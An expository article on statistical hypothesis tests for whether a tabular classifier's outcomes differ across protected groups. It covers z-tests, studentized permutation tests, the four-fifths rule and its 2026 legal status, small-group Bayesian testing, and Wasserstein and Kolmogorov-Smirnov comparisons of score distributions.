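# Statistical tests for whether a classifier's outcomes differ across protected groups in tabular benchmarks

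## What is being tested: groups, outcomes and chance

A statistical fairness test is used to judge whether a classifier treats groups of people differently or whether an observed difference could be due to sampling chance. The classifiers discussed here learn from tabular records, in which each row describes a person and each column a characteristic such as age, occupation or hours worked. Lenders, employers and courts use such classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or early release, and some have turned out to be biased. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) cites a US criminal justice tool that wrongly placed African-American offenders in the high-risk group more often than white offenders, and an Amazon screening tool that learned to penalize words such as "women's" in applicants' profiles.

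Any two groups drawn from a population will differ a little by chance, so a gap in a sample does not by itself show that a classifier's outcomes differ across groups in the population. *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (Si, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the auditor's task as working out whether a bias is intrinsic to the algorithm or due to randomness in the data.

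### Records, scores and decisions

Each record has features X, a protected attribute A and a label Y. The features are the columns that the classifier receives as input. The protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that defines the groups being compared. The label is the true outcome, coded 1 for positive and 0 for negative. A trained classifier uses X to compute a score h(X), its predicted probability that Y = 1. The decision D is 1 if h(X) is at least a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Taskesen and colleagues let A take two values. Si and colleagues allow any finite number and compare each group with a reference group. An auditor would handle race this way, and age after dividing it into bands.

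The auditor runs the test on an audit sample, which consists of records that the developer kept out of training and that were drawn independently from the population the classifier will serve. The model was fitted to its training records, so its behavior on them is a poor guide to its behavior on new people. Taskesen and colleagues point out that the same classifier can be fair relative to one distribution of people and unfair relative to another, so the choice of population matters too. The test treats the classifier as fixed and only the sample as random. A retrained model is a new classifier and needs a new test, even if the developer used the same data and changed only the random seed.

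The Adult dataset, drawn from 1994 US census data, is a standard benchmark for this work. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count 48,842 records, of which 45,222 remain after cleaning. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds 50,000 dollars. About a quarter of the records are positive, and the usual protected attributes are sex, race and age. Researchers treat "above 50,000 dollars" as a stand-in for a favorable decision such as a loan, although the prediction itself does not benefit or harm anyone. Adult also has known defects, which limit comparisons with other datasets.

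### Four criteria

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 0)

This formula does not use the label Y, which helps when labels are missing or may reflect past prejudice. It is a drawback when the labels are reliable, because a classifier can satisfy statistical parity without regard to the true outcomes, as Le Quy and colleagues note.

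Equal opportunity brings the label in. It requires equal rates of positive decisions among people whose true label is positive:

P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1)

In lending, this means that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Equalized odds also requires this equality among people with Y = 0, so applicants who would not repay must have the same chance of being mistakenly approved whatever their group. Le Quy and colleagues measure violations of equalized odds by adding the absolute differences between groups in these two approval rates, which gives a number between 0 and 2.

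These criteria can conflict. Suppose that 20% of men and 10% of women have a positive label, and that a classifier labels everyone correctly. It meets equalized odds exactly but misses statistical parity by 0.10. Many pairs of criteria conflict when the groups have different rates of positive labels, but some do not. For example, any classifier that meets equalized odds also meets equal opportunity. Taskesen and colleagues are therefore a little too broad when they state that, outside trivial cases, a classifier cannot satisfy several notions of fairness at once. The auditor has to choose a criterion before doing any statistics, because a test result cannot determine which one to use.

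Individual fairness compares individuals rather than groups. It requires that people who are similar under a chosen metric receive similar predictions. In one common form, the difference between two people's scores, |h(x) − h(x′)|, must not exceed a constant times the distance d(x, x′) between their records. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing d. If the metric puts a man and a woman with otherwise identical records close together, a large difference between their scores violates the constraint. But if it also gives heavy weight to an unbroken work history, the classifier may score many mothers lower without violating the constraint.

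### Why leaving out A is not enough

An obvious remedy is to withhold A from the classifier. The literature calls this fairness through unawareness, and Taskesen and colleagues say that it seldom guarantees any fairness. The rate of positive decisions in group a shows why:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(D = 1 | X = x) · P(X = x | A = a), summed over all possible records x

The first factor is the classifier's rule, which is the same for everyone. The second is the share of group a whose record is x, which the classifier does not affect. For example, a rule might approve exactly the people who work more than 50 hours a week. If 20% of men and 10% of women do, their approval rates are 0.20 and 0.10, even though the rule does not use sex.

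Features can also act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about A. Adult has a column for family relationship whose values include "husband" and "wife", so deleting the sex column hides the sex of very few married people. Le Quy and colleagues mention zip code as a proxy for race, and warn that removing every correlated feature might make the data much less useful for prediction. A test of statistical parity cannot distinguish a classifier that reconstructs sex from one that relies on a feature that happens to be more common among men, because both produce the same gap. The auditor therefore needs A for every record in the audit sample, even when the classifier never receives it.

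### From a gap to a test

Take an invented audit sample of 3,000 people.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Positive decisions | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Rate of positive decisions | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.167 |

The gap between the rates is 0.10, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5. Both numbers are effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is. The population values they estimate do not depend on sample size. Because the table has no labels, it can be used to assess statistical parity but none of the criteria that use Y.

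The null hypothesis is the claim that the auditor tries to reject, here that the classifier satisfies statistical parity in the population. The rates in the sample differ, but the population rates may not. To test this, the auditor computes a test statistic, a number that tends to grow as the data depart from the null hypothesis, such as the absolute gap between the sample rates. The auditor then needs calibration, which is knowledge of how the statistic behaves when the null hypothesis is true.

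For statistical parity, the null hypothesis is that decisions are unrelated to sex. The 500 positive decisions would then fall on 500 of the 3,000 people at random, and women would receive 167 of them on average, with a standard deviation of just under 10. The observed 100 is almost seven standard deviations below that average. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. For this table it is below one in a billion.

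Now shrink the sample to 20 men with 4 positive decisions and 10 women with 1. The gap is still 0.10 and the ratio still 0.5. But if 5 positive decisions fall at random on 30 people, a gap of 0.10 or more in one direction or the other turns up 64% of the time. The p-value is 0.64, and the auditor has learned almost nothing. (It would be a mistake to read this as a 64% chance that the classifier is fair. The calculation takes fairness as given, so it cannot also yield the probability of it.)

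The auditor fixes a significance level in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, which here means declaring a fair classifier unfair. With a correctly calibrated test at level 0.05, an auditor makes this error on at most about 5% of the fair classifiers tested. Si and colleagues object that purely algorithmic audits, which search for disparities without such calibration, do not control this error.

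Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on the true gap and the sample size. Suppose the population approval rates are 0.20 for men and 0.10 for women. With 2,000 men and 1,000 women, a test at level 0.05 is practically certain to reject. With 200 men and 100 women, its power is about 60% by the usual normal approximation, so an auditor would miss the difference about four times in ten.

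For this reason, failing to reject does not show that a classifier is fair. This is clear from the confidence interval, a range of values for the true gap computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For the full table, the interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.13. For the sample of 30 people, a rough calculation gives −0.16 to 0.36, which includes both zero and gaps much worse than the observed one. A finding of "no significant difference" from those 30 records would reflect the sample size more than the classifier's behavior.

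Very large samples create the opposite problem. With 30,000 men and 15,000 women, about the size of the Adult dataset, and approval rates near 0.20, a gap of only 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.01. Few people would call a classifier unfair because of a one-percentage-point gap, so some tests build in a tolerance, the largest difference the auditor accepts.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical standard for such gaps comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC (1978), adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold does not use a p-value. If the invented table described hiring, women would need a rate of at least 0.16, or 160 positive decisions, to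 reach it, but they have 100.

The ratio does not depend on sample size, so the rule can flag a gap that is due to chance and pass one that is statistically significant. The sample of 30 people has the same ratio of 0.5 as the full table, so it also fails the rule, although the evidence it provides is almost worthless. If both groups have a true rate of 0.20 and the auditor draws 200 men and 100 women, the lower observed rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one in roughly 35% of samples. The simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* also showed that the rule often signaled adverse impact where the populations did not differ, and that adding significance tests removed many of these false alarms. If the women's count in the full table rises from 100 to 165, the ratio becomes 0.825, which satisfies the rule, yet the p-value for the remaining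 gap is about 0.02.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The classifier refuses 80% of the men and 90% of the women, so the ratio of men's refusal rate to women's is 0.89. That disparity looks far milder than the 0.5 ratio for acceptances, though the decisions are the same.

The EEOC guidelines allow for these problems by stating that smaller differences may still amount to adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and that larger ones may not if they rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, accept that significance tests repair some of the rule's deficiencies, but they see a further difficulty in how developers use such tests. A court considers after the fact whether a practice has caused a disparity that warrants further scrutiny, whereas a developer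 who adopts the same test as a fairness metric uses it as a target while building the model. Once a developer has adjusted a model until a particular sample passes, the p-value from that sample can no longer be interpreted in the usual way.

The rule's legal standing is now weak. The guidelines apply the doctrine of disparate impact, under which an employment practice that looks neutral can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through its effects. On June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel described the guidelines as still in effect but concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute, because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. The opinion still allows statistical evidence as one factor in inferring intentional discrimination.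 The federal Office of Personnel Management then issued an interim rule removing references to the guidelines from its regulations.

*DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. It does not end disparate-impact claims by private plaintiffs or under state law. The EEOC also intends to rescind its part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had yet appeared. Until one takes effect, the four-fifths text stays in the EEOC's regulations, though federal enforcement is unlikely. Data scientists can still use 0.8 as a rough benchmark for a ratio, but these guidelines never supported that threshold outside employment.

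### Where to look for group dependence

Applying a threshold to a classifier's scores can hide differences between groups. For example, two groups may have equal approval rates while one group's scores cluster just above the cutoff. An auditor can look for dependence on A earlier in the computation, but this requires deeper access to the model. The auditor always needs A for each audit record, and also needs Y for criteria that condition on the true outcome.

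| Place of measurement | What the auditor compares across groups | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Rates of positive decisions, overall or among people with the same label | Yes-or-no outputs; stored decisions are enough |
| Scores | The whole distribution of predicted probabilities | Numerical outputs before the threshold |
| Gradients | How the score or the prediction error responds to small changes in a record | Usually the model's parameters, and a model with usable derivatives |
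| Representations | The vectors that the model computes before its output, or vectors derived from the model, such as feature attributions | Internal values; for some attribution methods, repeated queries are enough |

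## Comparing decision rates and error rates between groups

In the invented table of 3,000 people, men receive positive decisions at a rate of 0.20 and women at 0.10. The most direct test of this gap is to divide it by its standard error, the standard deviation the gap would have across repeated samples.

### The two-proportion z-test

A single yes-or-no decision with approval probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the approval rate among n independent decisions has variance p(1 − p)/n. The men and the women in the sample are different people, so the variances of their two rates add up. Under statistical parity both groups have the same p, and the standard error of the gap is

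SE = √[ p(1 − p) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of men and women. The auditor does not know p but can estimate it by pooling the groups, which gives 500/3,000 = 0.167. Then

SE = √[ 0.167 × 0.833 × (1/2,000 + 1/1,000) ] = 0.0144

z = 0.10 / 0.0144 = 6.9

When the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so an absolute value above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. A z of 6.9 gives a p-value of about four in a trillion. Squaring z gives 48, which is Pearson's chi-squared statistic for the same table. The likelihood-ratio test uses the same four counts.

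The normal approximation is unreliable in small samples. In the smaller example, with 20 men and 10 women, z is 0.69 and the approximate p-value is 0.49, while the exact calculation gave 0.64.

Pooling makes sense only under the null hypothesis of equal rates. A confidence interval does not assume equal rates, so the auditor estimates each group's variance separately. The standard error becomes √(0.20 × 0.80/2,000 + 0.10 × 0.90/1,000) = 0.0130, and the 95% interval for the difference is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.0130, or 0.074 to 0.126.

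### Conditioning on the true label

The same calculation tests equal opportunity if the auditor keeps only the people whose true label is positive. Suppose labels become available for the 3,000 people.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True label positive | 400 | 100 |
| Approved among them | 280 (0.70) | 60 (0.60) |
| True label negative | 1,600 | 900 |
| Approved among them | 120 (0.075) | 40 (0.044) |

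The approval rate among actual positives is the true positive rate, and the remaining share is the false negative rate. The gap in true positive rates is again 0.10, but the pooled rate is 340/500 = 0.68, the standard error is 0.052, and z is 1.92, with a p-value of 0.055. An auditor working at the 0.05 level would reject statistical parity but fail to reject equal opportunity, although the two gaps are the same size. The test results differ mainly because the sample is smaller, with 500 people, 100 of them women, instead of 3,000. The rest of the difference comes from the rates, since a yes-or-no outcome varies more when its probability is closer to one half.

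Taskesen and colleagues describe equal opportunity as a comparison of two conditional means and suggest Welch's t-test for it. Welch's test gives each group its own variance:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here x̄ is a group's average decision or score, s² is its sample variance, and the auditor compares t with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the variances and group sizes. For the true positives in the table, t is 1.84 and the p-value is about 0.07. Taskesen and colleagues add that the test needs an adjustment for random sample size, because the auditor does not choose how many qualified women the sample contains. In large samples, the auditor can treat the observed counts as given. Welch's test is most useful for average scores, because two groups with the same average score can have very different variances, whereas two groups with the same approval rate must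 have the same variance of decisions.

### Equalized odds needs a joint test

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. In the table, the gap in false positive rates is 0.031 (z = 3.0, p = 0.003). An auditor who tests each equality at the 0.05 level and rejects a classifier if either test is significant will wrongly reject almost 10% of the classifiers that meet equalized odds, since 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If the auditor instead requires both tests to be significant, a classifier that violates only one of the equalities will usually pass.

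The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each equality is tested at 0.025. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, applied this rule to four models that predict whether released prisoners will reoffend. The gaps in true positive rate between white and Black people ranged from 0.042 to 0.088, and all four models failed the test. However, Joshi obtained the rates by cross-validation, retraining each model 250 times with a different slice of the data held out, and treated the 250 results as separate observations in a t-test. Any two of the retrained models share more than 99% of their training records, so their results are far from independent. The test also describes a training procedure rather than one fixed classifier. The size of the gaps is still informative, but the test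 statistics, some of them above 90, are hard to interpret.

A joint test combines both gaps in one statistic. For equalized odds, the gaps are independent once the label counts are given, because one uses only people with positive labels and the other only people with negative labels. This reduces the complication from covariance that Taskesen and colleagues warn about, and the auditor can add the squares of the two z values. In the table this gives 3.7 + 9.0 = 12.7. Under equalized odds the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the p-value is 0.002.

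The covariance between the two estimated gaps matters when an auditor tests statistical parity and equal opportunity together, because the same approved applicants count toward both. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a survey of tests based on shuffling, gives the general form of the joint test. If T is the vector of d gaps and Σ̂ is its estimated covariance matrix, then T′Σ̂⁻¹T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis.

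Neither Bonferroni nor the joint test always has more power. If both z values are 2.0, each p-value is 0.046 and Bonferroni does not reject, but the joint test does, with a p-value of 0.018. If one z is 2.3 and the other is 0, Bonferroni rejects and the joint test does not.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test replaces the normal approximation with shuffling. For statistical parity in the table of 3,000 people it works as follows.

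1. Compute the observed gap, 0.10.
2. Leave every decision in place and shuffle the sex labels among the records, keeping 2,000 men and 1,000 women.
3. Compute the gap in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B = 999.
5. Count the shuffles whose gap is at least as large as the observed one in either direction, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

The added 1 counts the observed arrangement, so the smallest possible p-value with 999 shuffles is 0.001. The full table would almost certainly give this value.

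If decisions are unrelated to sex, every assignment of the sex labels is equally likely. A permutation test at the 0.05 level therefore has a Type I error rate of at most 0.05 at any sample size, with no assumption about the shape of the data. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), which uses a permutation test to compare how prediction errors are distributed across groups, formally states the null hypothesis that the group labels are exchangeable given the errors. This hypothesis implies that the whole distribution is the same in each group. For yes-or-no decisions, that is equivalent to equal approval rates, but for most other metrics, groups can have equal values and still have different distributions.

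### Why shuffling can give the wrong error rate

*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two null hypotheses. The strong null is that the two groups have the same distribution of features and labels, while the weak null requires only that a chosen metric, such as the false negative rate, be the same for both. Fairness criteria are weak nulls. A classifier can make errors at equal rates for men and women even if they differ in education, hours worked and income, and an auditor should not call it unfair because of those differences.

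In one simulation by DiCiccio and colleagues, two groups of 200 people each had a false negative rate of 10%, so the classifier was fair by this metric. But 80% of group A had positive labels, compared with 20% of group B. A permutation test at the 0.05 level rejected equal false negative rates in 12.2% of 10,000 runs.

The excess arises because shuffling whole records between the groups evens out their numbers of positive labels, which makes the gap less variable. Group A has about 160 people with positive labels and group B about 40, so the variance of the real gap is 0.09/160 + 0.09/40 = 0.0028. After shuffling, each group has about 100, and the variance falls to 0.09/100 + 0.09/100 = 0.0018. The standard deviation of the real gap is therefore 1.25 times that of the shuffled gaps. A cutoff set at 1.96 standard deviations of the shuffled gaps is only 1.57 standard deviations of the real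 gap from zero, so a fair classifier crosses it about 11.7% of the time, close to the simulated figure.

The remedy is to studentize the statistic. The auditor divides the observed gap by its estimated standard error, and divides each shuffled gap by a standard error computed from that shuffle. Both statistics then have a standard deviation near 1, whatever the label rates. In the same simulation, the studentized test rejected 4.9% of the time. DiCiccio and colleagues also tried a basic bootstrap, which resamples records with replacement within each group. Without studentization, the bootstrap test rejected 10.8% of the time.

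The theory comes from Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*. They prove that a studentized permutation test keeps its exact error rate when the two distributions are identical and approaches the right error rate in large samples when only the chosen parameter is equal. Their results also show when an ordinary shuffle goes wrong for a difference in means, such as a difference in average scores. With variances σ₁² and σ₀², the two quantities are approximately

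true variance of the gap: σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀

variance under shuffling: σ₁²/n₀ + σ₀²/n₁

Shuffling the group labels in effect swaps the group sizes in the variance formula. As a result, the test rejects too often when the smaller group has the more variable scores, and rejects too rarely and loses power when the larger group does. The original and swapped formulas agree when the groups are equally large or equally variable. Equal group sizes did not help in the simulation of false negative rates, because the sizes that matter there are the numbers of people with positive labels in each group.

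*Randomization Inference* compares two permutation tests on real earnings data from 50,742 people in a US population survey. The data were centered so that men and women had the same average log earnings, but men's still varied more (a variance of 0.531 against 0.392). In samples of 100 people, the plain permutation test rejected the true hypothesis of equal means too often, while the studentized one rejected at about the intended rate. A miscalibrated test may reject because the spreads differ, which can lead an auditor to name the wrong group as disadvantaged. With a studentized statistic at level 0.05, the chance of this error is at most about 2.5% in large samples.

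This problem affected FairTest, an open-source auditing package that shuffled data to test the correlation between a protected attribute and a model's errors. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated an age-like attribute that affected the spread of the errors but was uncorrelated with them. At the 0.05 level, FairTest's method rejected the true hypothesis of zero correlation in 75% of runs, and the studentized version rejected it in 4.3%. In another simulation, they tested the hypothesis that the errors were independent of the attribute, which was false by construction. FairTest's method rejected it in 1% of runs and the studentized version in 5%, no more often than if the hypothesis were true. Studentizing corrects the rate of false rejections when testing for zero correlation, but the test still cannot detect forms of dependence that correlation does not measure.

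### Shuffling within labels

DiCiccio and colleagues also describe shuffling group labels separately among people with positive true labels and people with negative ones. This keeps the number of positives in each group fixed, which removes the cause of the problem in their simulation. Their justification assumes that, within each true label, features have the same distribution in both groups. A test of yes-or-no decisions requires a weaker assumption. If the classifier meets equal opportunity, decisions among people with positive true labels have the same distribution in both groups, so shuffling group labels among those people gives an exact test. For the table with labels, the p-value is about 0.07.

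Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, build a joint test of equalized odds on a similar idea. For each person they draw an artificial protected attribute from the distribution of A given Y, without looking at the prediction. The artificial data satisfy equalized odds by construction. The auditor splits the audit sample in two and uses one half to fit a model that predicts the classifier's output from A and Y. On the other half, the auditor measures that model's error with the real attribute and then with many artificial ones. If the real attribute gives a lower error than nearly all of the artificial ones, A carries information about the output beyond what Y explains, and the test rejects. (The p-value formula in the 2020 preprint counts artificial errors at least as large as the real one. With squared error the inequality has to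 run the other way.)

This test works with more than two classes and with numerical predictions. In a simulated regression problem where 90% of people belonged to one group, it gave a p-value of 0.001 for an ordinary linear model and 0.452 for a model trained to approximate equalized odds. Its guarantee assumes that the auditor knows the distribution of group membership given the true outcome. With yes-or-no labels and a few groups, shuffling group membership among people with the same label avoids the need to estimate that distribution.

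### Evidence on Adult and COMPAS

DiCiccio and colleagues also ran permutation tests on two real datasets, Adult and COMPAS, whose label records whether a criminal defendant committed another crime within two years. They trained a logistic regression on each dataset without sex or race, then compared men with women at decision thresholds from 0 to 1. At either end of this range, everyone receives the same decision, so there are no gaps. The test detected gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates at different thresholds, so a finding for one threshold and metric does not necessarily hold for others. When the sample grew from about 950 to 4,500 records, the test could detect smaller gaps.

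The implementation divided all shuffled gaps by their common standard deviation instead of estimating a standard error for each shuffle, which saved computing time. This is reasonable in large samples, but the test's error rate is no longer exact under the strong null, because exactness requires treating the observed and shuffled data the same way.

Small groups remain difficult to test even when the Type I error rate is correct. *FairTree* (2026) presents an algorithm that searches for subgroups with unusually high prediction error. In its simulations, the smaller of two groups had 50 to 250 members. A version based on permutation tests kept its Type I error rate near 0.05 but had almost no power against moderate differences, while a version based on the fluctuation test detected some of them. This low power probably comes from how the algorithm uses the permutation test rather than from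 permutation itself, since Chung and Romano show that, in large samples, a studentized permutation test has the same power against small differences as the corresponding classical test.

### Small and intersectional groups

Intersectional groups, such as Black women over 65, combine several protected attributes and can be tiny even in a large dataset. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing, a procedure whose method depends on the amount of data. It tests whether the gap in approval rates between each group S and everyone outside it is zero.

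For large groups the procedure relies on a central limit theorem. Every person falls into one of four cells: approved or refused, inside S or outside. In large samples the shares of the four cells are approximately normal, and the gap is a smooth function of them, so it is approximately normal too. The variance simplifies to

p_S(1 − p_S)/n_S + p_R(1 − p_R)/n_R

where p_S and p_R are the approval rates inside and outside the group, and n_S and n_R are the numbers of people. This is the unpooled formula used above for the confidence interval. The resulting test, called a Wald test, divides the gap by the square root of this variance and gives z = 7.7 for the invented table, compared with 6.9 when the rates are pooled. The theorem adds generality, since the same argument covers equal opportunity, the ratio of approval rates and other metrics computed from such counts.

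The formula fails when a small group has an approval rate of exactly 0 or 1, because the estimated variance p_S(1 − p_S) is then zero, as if the auditor knew the group's true rate exactly. The procedure therefore switches to a Bayesian method if any of the four cells has fewer than 30 people. It starts with a flat prior over the four cell probabilities, updates it with the observed counts, and draws many sets of probabilities from the posterior, computing the gap in approval rates for each. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval, and the test rejects equal approval rates if the interval excludes zero.

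Ferrara and colleagues compared the methods on groups from the Adult data, where a negative gap means a lower approval rate than everyone else's:

| Group | People | Wald 95% interval | Bayesian 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
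| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The Wald test would indicate unfairness from data on just two girls, with an interval barely 0.01 wide. Bootstrapping gave the same interval because both girls were refused, so every resample contains only refusals. The Bayesian interval is wide enough to reflect how little can be inferred from two people. With 1,522 people, the methods give almost the same results.

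A drawback of the Bayesian method is that its credible intervals depend on the prior and do not guarantee a Type I error of 5% for every possible true rate. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat prior with a strong one based on training data, the interval for the two girls became −0.195 to 0.000. This was almost a rejection, but nearly all of the apparent precision came from the prior.

They also varied the cell size at which the procedure switches methods and counted the violations it detected across all Adult groups and data splits. The total fell from 1,159 with a cutoff of 1 to 1,097 with a cutoff of 30, and hardly changed as the cutoff rose to 1,000. This supports 30 as a workable choice, but it doesn't show that the 1,097 findings are correct, since nobody knows which gaps are real and the counts aren't corrected for testing many subgroups.

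Some groups are too small for the test to detect a disadvantage even if the classifier refuses every member. Ferrara and colleagues find that if a classifier refuses 90% of people overall, the smallest group that the test can find disadvantaged has 35 members, all refused. With a flat prior, after 35 refusals and no approvals, the probability that the group's true approval rate exceeds 0.10 is 0.9³⁶, or 0.023, just under the 0.025 that a 95% interval leaves in each tail. With 34 refusals, it is slightly over. Fewer refusals are needed when the overall refusal rate is lower. If the classifier refuses 30% of people overall, six refusals in a group of ten are enough. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the region below these limits a "no-power zone".

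### Where a fixed threshold and the test disagree

Many audits skip testing and flag any gap larger than a fixed value. Ferrara and colleagues compared their procedure with a threshold of 0.1 in either direction. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on 20 random splits of Adult and COMPAS, using two thirds of the records for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy averaged 87% on Adult and 71% on COMPAS. On each split, they audited groups defined by race, age, sex and every combination of these.

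The threshold and the test disagreed in both directions. For some small groups in both datasets, the gap exceeded 0.1 but the interval included zero, so the threshold flagged a violation without enough evidence of a difference. For one small COMPAS group, the threshold flagged a violation in about half of the splits, depending on which people were in the test set, while the test never rejected the null hypothesis. In Adult, a large group passed the threshold with a gap below 0.1, but its interval clearly excluded zero. A threshold on the gap multiplied by the group's share of the population did no better, because no single cutoff separated the groups for which the test rejected from the others.

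Agreement across the 20 splits is weaker evidence than agreement across 20 separate audits would be, because the test sets overlap and each split produces a newly trained classifier.

The test and the threshold give different results for large groups because the test checks for any nonzero gap, while the threshold is for large gaps. For the 1,522 Black people in the table, the Wald interval of −0.130 to −0.097 rules out a gap of zero but narrowly fails to show that the gap is larger than 0.1 in magnitude.

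## Comparing whole distributions of scores

An auditor often does not know which decision threshold matters. A credit bureau may sell its scores to lenders who each choose their own threshold, and a lender may use a score to set an interest rate without making a yes-or-no decision.

A test at one threshold can also miss a large difference. Suppose half of the men score 0.1 and half score 0.9, while half of the women score 0.4 and half score 0.6. Both groups have a mean score of 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier approves half of each. However large the sample, a calibrated test comparing the means or these approval rates would reject no more often than it does for a fair classifier. But when the threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of women approved falls from all to none, while the share of men approved stays at half.

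### The area between two curves

Let F₁(t) be the share of men who score t or less, and F₀(t) the same share for women. These are the groups' cumulative distribution functions, which rise from 0 to 1 as t increases. The type-1 Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores is the area between the two curves:

W₁ = ∫ |F₁(t) − F₀(t)| dt

In the example, the curves are 0.5 apart for t between 0.1 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.9, and they coincide everywhere else. The area between them is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3.

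W₁ is also the least average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024) show in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* that matching people of equal rank achieves this minimum. Here that pairs 0.1 with 0.4 and 0.9 with 0.6, so each score moves by 0.3. The auditor can compute the distance exactly by sorting the scores, without the entropy-regularized approximations common in higher dimensions. If the groups differ in size, the auditor matches equal shares of each group instead of individuals.

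For scores between 0 and 1, W₁ is the average gap between the two groups' approval rates over all thresholds. The share of a group that scores above t is 1 − F(t), so the gap at threshold t is |F₁(t) − F₀(t)|.

For yes-or-no decisions, the distance equals the statistical parity gap. If the approval rates are p₁ and p₀, the curves are flat at 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₀ between 0 and 1, so the area between them is a rectangle of height |p₁ − p₀| and width 1. For the invented table of 3,000 people, W₁ is 0.10. With more than two groups, Ye and colleagues take the largest distance between any pair.

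W₁ is never smaller than the difference in mean scores, but it can be much larger because advantages at one threshold do not cancel disadvantages at another. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) splits the area into a part where one group is ahead and a part where the other is. In the example each part is 0.15, so W₁ is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3 and the difference in mean scores is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.

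### The largest gap

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical distance between the two curves, which is the approval gap at the threshold where the groups differ most. It is 0.5 in the example. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at least as large as W₁, because W₁ is the average gap over all thresholds in that range.

W₁ can be small even when the KS statistic is large. If all men score 0.50 and all women 0.51, W₁ is only 0.01, but the KS statistic is 1, because a threshold of 0.505 would refuse every man and approve every woman. Ye and colleagues prove bounds that link the two measures and describe them as rather similar. However, their upper bound on the KS statistic is W₁ divided by the width of the region where the largest gap occurs. Here that width is also 0.01, so the bound is 1, which allows the largest possible gap despite the small W₁.

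The choice between the area and the largest gap can change which classifier looks fairer. *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers* (Jin, Li and Feng, 2024) compares two models trained on Adult to reduce the difference between men and women. The first had an area of 0.066 and a largest gap of 0.240, and the second had an area of 0.072 and a largest gap of 0.136. The first is slightly better on average over thresholds, but a lender who chose its worst threshold would produce a gap of 24 percentage points.

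A large gap may also be confined to a narrow part of the score range. On a bank marketing dataset, Jin and colleagues found a largest gap of 0.118 that arose because many predictions lay near 0.02. Their measure, maximal local disparity, discounts such narrow gaps. For each score, it takes the smallest gap within a distance ε on either side, and it reports the largest of these values. With ε = 0, it equals the KS statistic.

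In the example with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, maximal local disparity is still 0.5 at ε = 0.1, but it is 0 at ε = 0.2 because every interval of that width contains a point where the curves meet. So a value of 0 guarantees equal distributions only when ε is 0. Jin and colleagues found that the ranking of several training methods on Adult changed as ε increased, so an auditor should choose ε before looking at the results.

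### From a distance to a test

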